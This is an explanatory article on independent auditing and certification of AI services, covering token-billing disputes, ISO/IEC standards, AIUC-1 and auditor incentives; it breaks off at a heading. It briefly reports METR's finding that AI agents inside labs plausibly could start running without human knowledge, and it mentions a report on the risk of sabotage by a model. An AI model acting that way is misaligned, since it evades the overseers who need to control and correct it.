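# Third-party audit bodies for AI services: independence, neutrality and the standards-body model

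## What a third-party auditor of AI services does

A third-party auditor of AI services is an organisation that checks what an AI company claims about its products or its conduct, while neither selling those products nor using them. The auditor compares each claim with stated criteria and reports a conclusion, so that people who cannot see inside the company have something to go on. Company accounts, consumer goods and food supplies already go through outside checks of this kind. AI systems get less rigorous scrutiny than many of these, according to Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*. (Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that do such checks, among them the AI evaluator METR and the product tester UL Solutions, so they bring both experience and an interest.)

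The need for an outside auditor is easiest to see in billing. Language models read and write text in tokens, units about the size of a short word or part of one, and most AI services charge by the token. Many models also write out lengthy reasoning before they answer, and the customer pays for this reasoning without seeing it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for developers, gives a sample response in which 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are hidden reasoning. In the example in Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, 312 of 348 are. Anthropic's customers see either a summary of the thinking or none of it, and the company's own total is the "authoritative" one for billing. OpenAI also warns that a request can reach its length limit while the model is still reasoning, in which case the customer is charged but gets no answer.

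In July 2026, a developer who runs chess games between language models found an implausible token count in OpenAI's usage record. Ben_B (2026), in *Gpt-5.6*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, described a request for a single move that returned four visible characters. The record listed 21,064 reasoning tokens but 466,818 output tokens in total, although the request had capped output at 128,000. At the list price of $15 per million tokens, the answer cost about $7.00; 21,064 tokens would have cost 32 cents. Ben_B estimated the bill for two days of such calls at about $320 and the correct charge at about $36.

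Only OpenAI, which had issued the bill, could confirm the true token count. Other customers reproduced the pattern on their own accounts, which made a fault likely, but they couldn't see the hidden tokens. OpenAI's staff asked for request numbers and passed the case to a specialist team. Customers in another thread, *GPT-5.6 charged me way beyond max possible tokens*, reported a $250 charge for a single query, billed as 16 million tokens despite the same 128,000-token limit, and wrote that support had closed their tickets.

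### Three kinds of claim

The chess dispute is about quantity: how many tokens did the service generate? Claims about identity belong with it, because a provider that promises one model and quietly runs a cheaper one also charges for something the customer did not get. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills*, put both into one formula. Leave aside charges for tools, and suppose that the service really generates $T$ tokens but reports $\hat{T}$, and that the promised model is worth $q$ per token while the model actually running is worth $\check{q}$. The provider's extra profit is

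$$P = \hat{T}q - T\check{q} = (\hat{T} - T)\,q + T\,(q - \check{q}).$$

The term $(\hat{T} - T)\,q$ is the gain from overcounting, and $T\,(q - \check{q})$ is the gain from substitution. Suppose a service generates 1 million tokens but reports 1.5 million, and runs a model priced at $4 per million tokens in place of a $10 one. The customer pays $15 for $4 worth of service. Of the $11 difference, $5 comes from overcounting and $6 from substitution. The customer knows $\hat{T}$ and $q$ but cannot directly observe $T$ or $\check{q}$. Across four OpenAI models, Sun and colleagues found between 25 and 46 hidden reasoning tokens for every answer token. They show that providers have an opportunity to overcount, but they did not catch any provider doing so. An auditor who checks quantities can be useful even when nobody suspects fraud, as with the chess bill, which Ben_B treated as a software fault.

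Other claims concern a system's properties, such as how accurate it is, whether it treats groups of people differently, or whether it could help someone build a weapon. These claims are harder to audit because the answer depends on the test. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, points out that a biology exam may measure whether a model can assist with a biological weapon, or it may only measure knowledge of textbook microbiology. A token count exists whether or not anyone audits it, but to audit a dangerous capability, the auditor must first settle what would count as measuring it.

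Auditors also check whether a developer's staff follow its published safety policy, which testing the model will not reveal. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors look at governance records, the allocation of computing power and interviews with employees, and that they cover models the company uses only internally. This work requires very different skills from checking meters, which is one reason they also suggest consortia and subcontracting where a single auditor lacks the full range of skills.

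### Parties, and four words for checking

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for checks on products, services and organisations, classifies checkers by their relation to what they check. A first party provides the thing being checked, or is itself that thing. A second party has a user's interest in it. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in it. OpenAI's count of its own tokens is therefore a first-party check, and Ben_B's reconstruction is a second-party check.

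Whether an auditor is a first, second or third party depends on who controls the audit and whose interests the auditor represents, not on who is named in the contract. A consultant who carries out an internal audit under the company's control is a first party, even if the consultant works for a separate firm. Consumer protection regulators and consumer groups are second parties because they act on behalf of users.

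An evaluation measures or describes something, and need not pass or fail it. For example, METR studied AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). It concluded that such agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start running on their own without human knowledge, according to the summary in its *Progress Report* (2026). An audit also assesses how far something meets set criteria. A 2021 New York City law, for example, requires audits of AI tools that employers use in hiring.

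Certification is a third party's formal statement that something meets a requirement. (SIST's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the Slovenian edition of the same standard, calls such a statement by a company about itself a "declaration".) *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital-rights group, describes several recent US proposals to have independent verification organisations (IVOs) certify AI models in this way. Certification requires a passing result, unlike an audit, which can be valid even if the result is bad. Accreditation is a higher body's formal recognition that a certifier or auditor is competent and impartial. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme, with tiers and specialist endorsements, for auditors of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models.

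### What an auditor can have and still lack

ISO and IEC define independence as freedom from another's control or authority, and impartiality as objectivity about the outcome. Neutrality is broader and means favouring none of the parties that the audit affects, whether developer, competitor, customer, government or public. Competence is the ability to do the work. An auditor can have any one of these qualities and lack the other three, and the chess bill can illustrate all four cases.

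A campaign group that takes no money from AI companies is independent, but it is not impartial if it set out to prove overcharging, not neutral if it speaks only for customers, and not competent if it cannot read a server log. The provider's billing engineers are competent, probably more so than anyone else, but they work for one side and may have their own code to defend. A trainee in the provider's internal audit department may be impartial, yet draw a salary from the company, misread half the logs and be allowed to show the result only to management. A panel would have only neutrality if developers and customers appointed equal numbers of its members and could dismiss them at will, none of the members were engineers, and it settled every dispute by splitting the difference. Such a panel would have set Ben_B's bill at $178, a figure that nobody's evidence supports.

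Independence is the easiest of the four for outsiders to check, because they can look at contracts, shareholdings and job histories. They can mostly only infer impartiality, so proposed safeguards tend to regulate ties between auditors and the companies they audit. Brundage and colleagues, for example, ask for disclosure of financial relationships and cooling-off periods for staff who move between the two.

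### Two senses of separation from billing

An auditor of AI services should be separate from billing, which means in part that its own fee must not depend on what it finds. An auditor paid a share of recovered overcharges gains by finding some. If the provider picks the auditor and can drop it the next year, the auditor has a reason to find none.

The other sense is that the auditor must not rely on the provider's own meter for evidence. Ben_B added up the token counts that OpenAI's system had returned, multiplied them by the published prices, and got $112.437 for one model and $207.855 for another, exactly the amounts on the company's dashboard. An auditor who compared the invoice with the usage record would have approved the bill, but if Ben_B is right, the record itself was wrong.

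Ben_B's own timers provided better evidence. If the large count was real, the worst call would have had to produce about 2,000 tokens a second for 226 seconds. On the small count, all 715 calls ran at between 60 and 92 tokens a second. This is persuasive but falls short of a measurement. The small count also came from OpenAI's usage record, so the timers can only help establish which of the company's two figures is believable, not provide a separate count. Researchers have proposed more direct ways for outsiders to check hidden token counts, including *CoIn* (2025).

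An auditor can be financially independent of the provider and still rely on it for evidence, as when a charity funds the audit but the auditor reads only the provider's dashboard. A firm that collects evidence with its own instruments still lacks financial independence if it receives a bonus for favourable reports.

The same problem arises outside billing, with the developer's own test results in place of the meter. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes assessments that confirm a developer's work, by reviewing or re-running its tests, from assessments in which outsiders apply their own methods. Reviewing documents is the weaker check because, as the Forum acknowledges, documentation describes the intended design, which may differ from what actually runs.

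### From claim to use

An auditor starts from a claim, sets criteria, gathers evidence, reaches a judgement and issues a report for others to use. Bias can enter at every step, including when others use the report after the auditor's work is finished.

A company that chooses the claim to be audited can pick one it is sure to pass, or one so narrow that passing means little. Legislators can also set the scope too narrowly by accident. In CDT's assessment, New York's hiring-tool law appears too narrow to meaningfully change employers' behaviour.

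ISO/IEC's definition of an audit puts criteria before evidence. This order matters because an auditor who has already seen the results can bend the criteria to fit them. Sometimes the criteria are missing. In *Question about GPT-5.6 API cache read/write token billing*, another July 2026 thread, a customer asked about a request of 4,583 input tokens. OpenAI's record showed 3,945 tokens read from a cache, a store of text the system had already processed, and 4,580 written to it, for a total of 8,525. Customers could not tell whether one token could properly count as both. Only the provider could confirm that the count was wrong, and someone replying for the company then called it an accounting bug and promised to calculate refunds.

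The gap in standards is wider for tests of dangerous capabilities, since the Frontier Model Forum reports that no technical standards exist for them and that results are hard to compare. Without a standard, whoever decides how to test has a good deal of influence over the result. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to define their own metrics, so that they do more than validate the approach a company has picked.

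The audited company usually holds the evidence and decides what to hand over, and its selection can bias the auditor's findings even if every document is genuine. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied substantially on non-public material, including internal test suites and a staff survey, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR had seen some of this material through other collaborations.

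A reviewer's wish to please its client mainly affects its judgements. METR (2026) concluded that the same section of Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. In METR's view, the survey gave little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing. A reviewer worried about the next contract could have called the survey adequate, and few outsiders would have known better. METR's published disagreement shows that an outside reviewer can deliver an unwelcome finding under a voluntary arrangement, but one case cannot show how often reviewers hold back.

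The danger at the reporting stage is that someone will tone down or withhold a negative result. Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely reveals whether this has happened. In its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR addresses redactions with a blanket statement that, except where the text notes otherwise, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. The statement makes clear exactly what readers have to trust METR about.

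The last group is the relying parties, who act on an audit result without having commissioned it. They may read too much into the result, and the auditee's sales department may encourage them. A certificate for one version of one model can turn into a general reputation for safety. ISO/IEC tie each such statement to a stated scope and add that it does not by itself carry a legal guarantee. AI audit results can also go out of date quickly because companies constantly alter their systems. Brundage and colleagues warn that a sound conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, and they propose that findings should lapse automatically once their key assumptions no longer hold.

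### Why publication is not enough

Outsiders could do much of this checking themselves if companies published all their evidence, but Sun and colleagues explain why providers of AI services will not do so. A model's raw reasoning is long and messy, rivals could use it to copy the model, and attackers could use it to get round the safeguards. Safety records raise similar difficulties, and many make sense only to an expert. If a company publishes only a summary, the summary is another claim that outsiders need to check.

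An auditor can examine a company's confidential material and publish a conclusion about it. In March 2026, for example, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version of its report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, and METR published its own review (METR, 2026). Outsiders still cannot see the evidence, so they have to trust the auditor instead of the company. This helps them only if the auditor has less reason than the company to slant the conclusion.

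## How standards writers, certifiers and accreditors check one another

People who rely on an auditor need some reason to think it competent and impartial, but few can check this themselves. Regulated industries deal with this problem by dividing the work among several organisations. For example, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes safety requirements for electric kettles. A certifier tests a manufacturer's kettle against them and issues a certificate. An accreditor, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), examines the certifier by reading its files, questioning its staff and watching some of its work. Accreditors from other countries examine UKAS.

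A firm that wrote the kettle standard and tested the kettles without oversight could attract manufacturers by lowering the requirements or by testing carelessly. When separate bodies do this work, the certifier cannot change the requirements, and an accreditor checks how carefully it tests.

No body stands above the accreditors, so they evaluate one another. Those that pass sign an agreement to accept each other's accreditations, which lets a certificate issued in one country count in another. Each signatory could suffer if another becomes lax, because it has promised to treat that accreditor's approvals as equal to its own. But evaluators also have a reason to be lenient, since their peers will evaluate them in a few years.

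Accreditors check whether a certifier has sound methods, capable staff and protection against conflicts of interest. They don't retest the products, and a certifier that has all of these can still misjudge a particular one. Certifiers also pay their accreditors, much as manufacturers pay certifiers, so accreditation does not remove the problem of an auditor being paid by the company it examines.

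### A standard for each role

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish rules for products and for the organizations that do the checking. The main rules for these organizations are as follows.

| Standard | Whom or what it covers | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17000 | Vocabulary for all the others | Whether an evaluator counts as a third party |
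| ISO/IEC 17011 | Accreditors | UKAS deciding whether a firm is fit to certify AI companies |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies | An examination of one particular AI system |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Certifiers of management systems | A certificate that a developer has procedures for AI risk and follows them |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifiers of products, processes and services | A certificate that a chatbot meets set requirements |
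| ISO/IEC 17029 | Bodies that verify or validate claims | A statement that last quarter's token counts were right |

An accreditor working under ISO/IEC 17011 (2017) may not sell the services it accredits or advise the firms that sell them. The people who assess a certifier may not decide whether to accredit it, and the accreditor must reassess each certifier at least every five years.

Inspectors examine a particular item, such as one boiler or one bridge, and often rely on professional judgement. The 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17020 sorts inspection bodies into three types by independence. A type A body takes no part in designing, making, supplying, owning, using or maintaining the kind of item it inspects, and does not belong to a company that does. A type B body is a separate unit within such a company and inspects only for its parent. A type C body also belongs to such a company, but it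 may work for outsiders and need not be a separate unit, as long as nobody inspects an item they helped to make. An AI evaluator that builds no models could aim for type A. A developer's in-house testing team would fit type B. If the developer began testing its rivals' models, it could be type C at best.

ISO/IEC 17029 (2019) applies to bodies that confirm claims. These bodies verify claims about things that have already happened by checking whether they are true, and validate claims about a future use or result by checking whether they are plausible. OpenAI's record of 466,818 output tokens for a single chess move is a claim that such a body could verify, and ISO/IEC 17029 is probably the closest fit for billing disputes. The resulting statement would cover only that record, and would still be true if the meter became inaccurate the next day. A customer who wants assurance about next month's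 bills needs someone to certify the metering as a continuing service under ISO/IEC 17065 and to keep checking it.

### Rules meant to keep a certifier impartial

ISO/IEC 17065 and ISO/IEC 17021-1 contain the rules on impartiality that matter most for AI. In July 2025, ISO published ISO/IEC 42006, its standard for certifiers of AI management systems, which still cited the 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17065 and the 2015 edition of ISO/IEC 17021-1 (ISO, 2025).

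Under both, a certifier must look for threats to its impartiality continually, not just when it takes on a client, and must be able to show what it has done about each one. Threats can come from ownership, shared staff, contracts, joint marketing or commissions paid for referring clients. ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers four general sources of bias:

- self-interest, where the certifier gains from a pass
- self-review, where it would be judging its own work
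- familiarity, where its auditors have come to trust the client too readily
- intimidation, where someone threatens to replace or report them

ISO and IEC also acknowledge there that the client's fee is a potential threat to impartiality, but they still allow the client to pay it.

The rules against self-review are the strictest. A product certifier may not design, make, install, distribute or maintain what it certifies, and may not sell consultancy to its clients. The ban also covers the rest of its legal entity and any companies it controls, so it cannot move the consultants into a subsidiary. A certifier of management systems may not sell advice on such systems to anyone. If it has done internal audits for a company, it should wait at least two years before certifying that company's system. It also may not hint that certification will be quicker or cheaper for clients who hire a particular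 consultant.

The people who gather the evidence cannot decide the outcome. Under ISO/IEC 17065, only people who took no part in the testing may review the results and decide whether to certify, though one person may do both. Auditors of management systems likewise cannot make the certification decision on their own audits. An auditor who has spent a week with the client's staff may find it awkward to fail them, whereas the person who decides has not met them. But both work for the same certifier and have an interest in keeping the client.

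A product certifier must also have a formal arrangement, often a committee, through which groups with a significant interest in its certificates can comment on its impartiality, and no single interest may dominate. For an AI certifier, the members might come from developers, business customers and consumer groups. If the certifier's management ignores them, they may go to the accreditor or the authorities, but they must still respect confidentiality. Of all these rules, this one comes closest to safeguarding neutrality, because it gives a say to people who neither pay for certificates nor issue them. The 2015 edition of ISO/IEC 17021-1 is looser for certifiers of management systems, which must consult interested parties about impartiality but may do so through a committee or by other means.

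An accreditor can enforce rules like these fairly well when a conflict of interest shows up in a contract or an organisation chart, but it will have more trouble with a certifier that has no forbidden ties and simply wants to keep the client.

### One company and its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate

ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, objectives and processes by which an organisation governs the AI it provides, develops or uses. Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI agents to audit and advisory firms, is one company that has announced certification to the standard.

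A company that wants certification decides which products and offices its AI management system will cover, assesses the risks, and writes its policies. It also lists the controls it has adopted from the standard and explains why it left any out. It then applies to a certifier. The certifier must judge whether it has people who understand the company's kind of AI and work out how long the audit should take, based partly on how many people are involved in the company's AI work.

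The Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes a two-stage audit. In stage 1 the auditors review the documents and the design of the system. In stage 2 they check whether the system works in practice. For example, if company policy calls for a risk assessment before each release, they might ask for the assessments for several releases and check that each is dated before the launch. Someone else at the certifier then decides whether to grant the certificate. It lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year, and the certifier can suspend, narrow or withdraw it, subject to appeal.

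ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements for the certifier. The final draft that ISO (2025) circulated early that year requires the certifier to define what its staff need to know about AI techniques, AI law and the client's line of business, with separate definitions for those who plan the audit, those who carry it out and those who make the certification decision. Knowing about computer vision does not qualify an auditor to examine a language model, and a system that detects fraud raises different problems from one used in healthcare. Because one person may not have all the necessary skills, the draft allows certifiers to put together a team.

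The drafters also widened the ban on consultancy. A certifier may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk. It may teach a public course from generic material, but not an in-house course for a client. It may visit a client before the audit to settle the scope and check readiness, but it may not use the visit to shorten the audit. It may not do a client's internal audits, and the drafters added that this applies even if they are called inspections or assessments. The published edition's contents list still includes clauses on conflicts of interest and on liability (ISO, 2025).

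Accreditors were already granting accreditations in this field before those rules, ISO/IEC 42006, were published. According to the audit firm Sensiba, the US accreditor ANAB granted its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 in September 2024. Sensiba says it received its own in May 2025. The certifier BSI advertises accreditation from ANAB, UKAS and the Dutch accreditor RvA. BSI is also Britain's national standards body, so even in the established system one organisation can be both a standards writer and a certifier.

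A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 is reasonable evidence that the company has a management system and was following it when the auditors looked, but it does not show that any model is safe. A company can identify a danger, record it, accept it through the procedure in its own policy and release a model that hurts someone, without necessarily breaching the standard. The insurance rules in the draft of ISO/IEC 42006 reflect this limit. A certifier must carry cover in proportion to its clients' turnover. The cover is for damage that arises from failures to meet ISO/IEC 42001, and ISO states that this is not product liability. A certificate would not have settled the chess bill either, because the auditors might have found a sound procedure for handling billing complaints while the meter kept overcounting.

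The certificate also omits the problems found during the audit. When auditors find a serious failing, the company normally gets a chance to correct it before the certification decision, and the public sees only the certificate. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) argue in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* that auditors should report what they found even if the company fixed it before release. In their view, a company that submits an unsafe system and expects the audit to catch the problems has already failed to build a safe one. They add that an audit should arouse suspicion if it finds no record of problems caught by the company's own monitoring.

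They do not conclude that examining a company's processes is pointless. Someone who tampers with the training data, for instance, may leave no visible sign in the finished model, so an auditor who tests only the model could miss it. Regulators of drugs and nuclear power oversee design for similar reasons. It makes sense to check both the process and the product, and ISO allows a certifier to use an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as part of a product certification under ISO/IEC 17065, to avoid repeating some of the work. But product certification needs product requirements, and the Frontier Model Forum reports that no technical standards exist for dangerous capabilities.

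### SOC 2 examinations and the AIUC-1 certificate

American companies often ask a software supplier for a SOC 2 report instead of an ISO certificate. Licensed, independent accountants assess the supplier's controls over its information systems against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), as Umesh (2026) explains in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*. In a "Type 2" examination, they test whether the controls worked over a period of months. They then write an opinion and list the tests they ran and the exceptions they found. A customer who reads past the opinion can therefore learn which controls failed, information that an ISO certificate does not include.

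SOC 2 also divides these roles differently. The AICPA writes the criteria and runs the programme in which accountants from other firms review the auditors' work. State boards, which license accountants, do part of an accreditor's job. The Journal of Accountancy, the AICPA's magazine, reports that the institute has issued guidance to help the programme's reviewers identify risks in SOC 2 work.

A supplier decides how much of its business a SOC 2 report covers. The report must cover security, but "processing integrity" (whether a system processes data completely and accurately) is optional. An AI company could therefore have a clean SOC 2 report that does not cover how it counts tokens.

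In October 2026 the AICPA joined with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that sells insurance for AI agents, to offer SOC 2 examinations together with AIUC's certificate, AIUC-1. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the partners call the combination the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. AIUC-1 covers the agent itself rather than the management around it. An audit firm reviews documents and operations once a year, and AIUC tests the agent's behaviour every quarter. Fieldguide, which also holds AIUC-1, describes thousands of adversarial scenarios, based on real incidents, that try to provoke the agent into misbehaving.

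With annual audits alone, if a company replaces its underlying model a month after its audit, customers could wait eleven months for anyone to examine the new one. Quarterly retesting cuts that wait to three months at most. That is still slow if, as Brundage and colleagues warn, a sound finding can become misleading within days or weeks. The certificate reflects only the annual audit, so in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser, a security executive, advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results. Zeltser also points out that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent". The supplier can therefore decide what counts as one and which of its agents to put forward. Paperwork alone can be enough to satisfy some controls on safety and social effects.

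AIUC also combines roles that the kettle industry keeps separate. It writes AIUC-1, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certified companies can buy. The supplier chooses its auditor from firms that compete for repeat business. Zeltser compares the design to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and ratings became inflated.

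AIUC's founders reply that the insurance keeps them honest, because the company loses money when an agent it has certified causes damage. This is a better answer than most certifiers could give, since few pay anything when a certified product fails. But the incentive only applies to losses that AIUC has insured. If a certified agent treats job applicants unfairly and none of them finds out, nobody makes a claim and AIUC pays nothing. AIUC also earns a fee without any exposure to loss when a supplier buys the certificate but not the insurance. An outside accreditor with the power to watch AIUC's tests and examine failed cases would cover some of what the insurance misses.

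Much of the praise for AIUC-1 comes from firms with a stake in it. In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece in *Fortune*, Desai (2026) calls the joint offering a promising step towards more rigorous assessments. Desai runs Schellman, the first audit firm that AIUC accredited. Fieldguide's announcement of its own certificate also quotes Desai on how rigorous the testing was. KPMG obtained a certificate for one of its AI agents and said it would join the consortium of more than 250 security leaders that helps shape AIUC-1. These statements are useful evidence of who does what, but weak evidence of whether the tests are any good.

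Desai does make one argument that holds up without relying on Schellman's word. If a firm helped to design a developer's safety controls, Desai writes, its objectivity in assessing them deserves scrutiny. The ISO rules rest on the same idea. (A firm like Schellman, which specialises in assessments, would also lose less under such a rule than rivals with large consulting arms.)

### Whether fixed standards can keep up

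Manheim and colleagues doubt that any fixed standard can work for AI, because one written today is unlikely to be adequate in a year. In less than a year, ChatGPT went from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and then gained the ability to read and produce images. An audit standard that suited the original product would not have covered the later one.

A model can also become more dangerous without changing. In early 2023, outside programmers released AutoGPT, a program that chained several copies of a model together to pursue a plan. Developers had assumed that models that only produced text could not carry out projects with many steps, and no internal audit had tested for this in advance. Similarly, a model that poses no biological risk today may pose one when better tools for designing organisms appear. A published test can also become less useful over time, because its questions can end up in training data.

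These examples are convincing for tests of what a model can do, but much less so for the rest of the system. The rule that nobody should certify what they helped to design was sound in 2012, and new models do not weaken it. Nor do they change the basic task of counting tokens. A requirement to assess risks before a release can remain useful through many generations of models if somebody keeps the list of risks up to date. ISO/IEC 42001 has the advantage of ageing slowly, but this is largely due to a limitation: it does not specify how any model must behave.

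Formal revision is slow. The AICPA published proposed changes to the SOC 2 criteria in late October 2026 and will take comments until January 15, 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). KPMG, which sells SOC 2 work, expects the new criteria to cover technologies such as AI. The comment period alone will last most of a quarter, in which time AIUC would retest every agent it has certified. ISO's way of citing other standards adds more delay. ISO/IEC 42006 cites the 2015 edition of ISO/IEC 17021-1 by date, and ISO states that only the cited edition applies for dated references. Improvements to the general rules for certifiers will therefore not automatically become part of the rules for AI.

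Manheim and colleagues propose a permanent AI audit standards board to revise the rules continuously. It would include developers, auditors, regulators and people whom AI systems have harmed, and it could declare a rule obsolete, which nobody can do at present. It would mainly set out how to audit, leaving legislators to decide what AI systems may do. An auditor could then report, for example, that a company trained its model on copyrighted books, without deciding whether that should be allowed.

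The case for the board rests mostly on comparisons with other industries, and the comparison with accounting is of limited help. Manheim and colleagues credit the US Financial Accounting Standards Board with making auditors report misstatements, but that board writes the rules for company accounts. The closer precedent is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which writes the rules for auditing public companies. Permanent boards can also be slow; the Financial Accounting Standards Board took from 2006 to 2016 to replace its rules on leases.

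AIUC updates its AIUC-1 standard every quarter, according to Sensiba, which holds provisional accreditation as an AIUC-1 auditor. So a standard for AI can change quickly, at least when one company controls it. A board with many members would have to settle its disagreements at the same pace, and large developers would probably be best able to attend every meeting. Frequent revision also makes certificates harder to compare. An agent certified in March and another certified in September may have passed different tests, and a buyer who sees the same badge on both would not know.

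A board could limit these problems by revising only the parts that go out of date. Rules on conflicts of interest and on who makes the decision could stay in ISO standards, which change slowly and apply across industries. The board would update the catalogue of threats and tests several times a year, and each certificate would list the version used, the exact model tested and the date the result expires. The board would also need to keep some test questions secret from developers, or models could learn the answers.

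## Who pays the auditor, and how to separate the fee from the finding

Companies usually pay their own auditors and certifiers, which ISO and IEC allow. How much the fee matters depends on what the auditor would gain or lose by reporting findings the client would dislike.

### When leniency pays

Suppose an auditor has found a serious fault and can either report it or issue a false clean report. Let $V$ be the value of the client's future business, $q$ the added chance that an adverse report loses it, $p$ the chance that someone exposes a false clean report, and $L$ the auditor's loss if that happens. Honesty then costs the auditor $qV$ on average, and leniency costs $pL$. Honesty pays when

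$$pL > qV.$$

In the table's example, the client is worth $2 million in future business to the auditor, and being exposed would cost the auditor $20 million. The second row adds backchecks, in which someone else repeats a sample of the auditor's measurements. The third row has no backchecks, but the client cannot drop the auditor, which an outside body assigns.

| Situation | Average cost of honesty | Average cost of leniency | What pays |
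|---|---|---|---|
| Client chooses the auditor | 0.5 × $2m = $1m | 0.02 × $20m = $0.4m | Leniency |
| Backchecks raise the chance of exposure to 10% | 0.5 × $2m = $1m | 0.1 × $20m = $2m | Honesty |
| Outside body assigns the auditor | 0 × $2m = $0 | 0.02 × $20m = $0.4m | Honesty |

In the first row, exposure would cost the auditor ten times what the client is worth, but it is so unlikely that the auditor still profits from leniency. Leniency would become unprofitable only if the chance of exposure rose above 5%.

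Outside assignment looks like the neater remedy because it makes honesty free. But a proper audit costs money, and an auditor who skips the measurements and writes a clean report saves that money. If the saving is $c$, honesty pays only when

$$pL > qV + c.$$

An auditor who receives a guaranteed fee and whose work is never checked has a financial incentive to skip the audit. If an outside party assigns the auditor, someone therefore also needs to check at least some of the auditor's work.

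Real auditors do more than compare two sums. Many would report the fault even if it lost them money, because their professional ethics require it. Others may soften a finding without noticing. Concern for their reputation with other clients can make auditors stricter, because outsiders give more weight to a strict auditor's reports, or more lenient, because companies with something to hide seek out lenient auditors. The formula also treats an audit firm as one person, although the partner who would lose the client may not be the one harmed by a scandal.

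### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on these remedies comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Plants there that could pollute heavily must hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the air and waste water, and reports to the state's pollution board. The High Court set up the system in 1996 with several safeguards, including a ban on any firm auditing a plant more than three years in a row and a power for the board to strike off auditors who file false reports. But the plants choose and pay their auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, when a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000. At those prices, many auditors cannot have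 been taking all the measurements.

With the board's help, the researchers ran an experiment on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. A random draw left 240 plants under the old rules and put 233 under new ones:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough for an honest audit and a small profit.
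- Staff from independent engineering colleges backchecked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They came unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor.
- In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the backchecks got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of plants under the old rules, where auditors did not expect to be checked. Many of the false reports from these plants were just under the legal limit. For airborne particles, auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit and only 7% above it. The colleges found 19% in that range and 59% above the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. Vehicle inspectors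 may do something similar. Pierce and Snyder's *Discretion and manipulation by experts* found a sudden drop in the distribution of emissions results at the legal threshold.

Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as legal. They still put 39% of plants in the band just below the particle limit, where the backchecks found 14%, so some false reporting continued. Several audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the same year and reported more pollution under the new ones, so the improvement did not come simply from recruiting more honest firms.

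About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured pollution at both groups of plants and found that it was also lower under the new rules, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. For one common measure of organic pollution in water, a change of that size is larger than the legal limit. The dirtiest plants accounted for almost all of the reduction, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The board's penalties probably explain this. When its own inspectors found a plant at more than ten times the limit, the board threatened to close it or cut off its utilities over 70% of the time. For plants less than 50% over the limit, it did so in under 10% of cases. Accurate reports seem to have changed behaviour mainly where plants expected someone to act on them.

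The four reforms were introduced together, so their individual effects cannot be separated. Higher pay alone is unlikely to explain the results. The researchers estimate that honest work cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per plant than the old routine, while the new fee was only 21,000 rupees higher than the old price. Without backchecks, an auditor could have kept the increase or passed some of it back to the plant. The accuracy bonus has some separate evidence behind it, because reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonus began. But every auditor under the new rules became eligible at the same time, so another change at that time may have caused the jump.

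A backcheck rate of 20% is a stronger deterrent than it sounds. An auditor who falsifies one reading has an 80% chance that nobody repeats it, but one who falsifies ten has only about an 11% chance of escaping every backcheck, if the checks are independent. The researchers estimate that the reforms cost about $1,300 extra per plant and produced about $7,300 in benefits from cleaner air and water, though they call these figures far from definitive. They also warn that two years may be too short to reveal some problems, such as backcheckers starting to collude with auditors.

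Token counts are like particle readings in that a second auditor with access to the same records should get the same number. But two competent evaluators testing for dangerous capabilities can honestly reach different results. If their pay depended on agreeing with the backcheck, each would have a reason to use the most conventional test instead of the most revealing one. An accuracy bonus could therefore work well for billing audits and badly for safety audits, although repeating some of the tests would still help expose carelessness or fraud.

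### Bond ratings

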